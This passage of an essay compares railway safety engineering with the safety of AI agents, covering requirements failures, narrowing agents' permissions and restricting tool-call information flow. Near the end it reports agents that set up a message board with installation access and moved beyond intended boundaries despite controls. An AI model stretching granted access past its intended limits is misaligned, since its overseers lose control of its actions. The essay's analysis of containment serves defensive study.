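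To compare AI with older critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that the requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the specification, and finally set out the whole argument that it is safe.

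They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify the finished system against its requirements. The failures came from the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Railways have had both kinds of failure. The loose wire at Clapham Junction was a departure from a sound design, and the loss of speed limits on the Cambrian lines came partly from a missing requirement.

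The makers of general-purpose AI models do not know every place where customers will use them, so they cannot list all the hazards. Nobody understands in detail how a model works, so engineers cannot verify it as they would ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing a model from the outside gives very low confidence for critical uses. In 2024 they also complained that the company and government safety frameworks they had examined did not mention guards or several layers of defence. That complaint is now partly out of date, because in November 2026 OpenAI described a layered approach that includes isolated environments, blocking and monitoring.

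The booking company has an easier task than a model's maker, because it knows what its service is for. It can also verify the permission system, which is ordinary software, even if nobody can verify the agents. But verification would prove only that the system enforces the table. The table could still miss real hazards, which would be an error in the requirements, as it was for the aircraft designers.

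### Could agents' work become as narrow as a railway's?

Railways also started without a neat list of hazards. *Back to the Future*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Warwick's computer science department, describes their history as "a process of circumscription" that gradually narrowed what could happen and what people could decide. In the early days, passengers might ride on the roof and jump off to retrieve a hat. On one Scottish railway, the engine driver decided what to do after an accident or delay if the staff disagreed. Over time, railways controlled access to the tracks, adopted a standard time, wrote formal procedures and fitted equipment that prevented certain choices. Eventually, so few unexpected things could happen that machines could run the trains.

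The slides only outline the history, but they fit the development of tokens, block working and interlocking. They also list conspiracy among the ways people might undermine a railway's safety, although the equipment they describe deals mainly with mistakes and breakdowns. A later version of *Back to the Future* adds that automation required "experiment and practice" and is "never totally foolproof". The accidents at Bad Aibling and Larissa, where staff could bypass the equipment, support this.

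Some people objected to the narrowing. In 1861, after the collision in Clayton Tunnel, John Chester Craven of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway wrote that his board feared the telegraph would increase the risk of accidents by taking responsibility away from drivers. Critics of interlocking said it would stop staff from using their judgement in an emergency. They had a point, because when equipment fails, someone has to move the trains. But allowing staff that discretion all the time would have been much more dangerous.

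*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar narrowing for AI. Developers would build agents for particular tasks, use STPA to find the hazards, and control where information can go. For example, an agent that reads customers' card details might be unable to send them outside the company. The paper points out that a tool call's result often becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence everything the agent does afterwards. Restricting what the agent can receive and send would limit the damage from a misleading result.

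But the loss could be large. Companies use agents partly so that nobody has to work out every step beforehand. If an agent can perform only four fixed actions in a fixed order, an ordinary program might do the job more cheaply and be easier to check. Dividing a broad task among narrow agents also creates more handovers, any of which could go wrong as the one at Abermule did.

A compromise would be to restrict only what agents can do to shared resources. They could reason freely and experiment on private copies, as Cursor's workers did, but change the live service only through a short list of permitted actions. This would keep much of their usefulness in programming, where copies are easy to make. It would help less when agents negotiate with a supplier or answer a customer, because the conversation is itself the action.

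Even a narrow permission may allow more than its designers expect. The July agents set up their message board using only the access they needed to install software. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents moved "beyond the intended boundaries despite existing controls". Before relying on a boundary, a company would have to test everything an agent could do with its access, and repeat the test when it adopted a more capable model. Companies may replace their agents' models several times a year, which would leave them far less time to find weak boundaries than the decades railways had.
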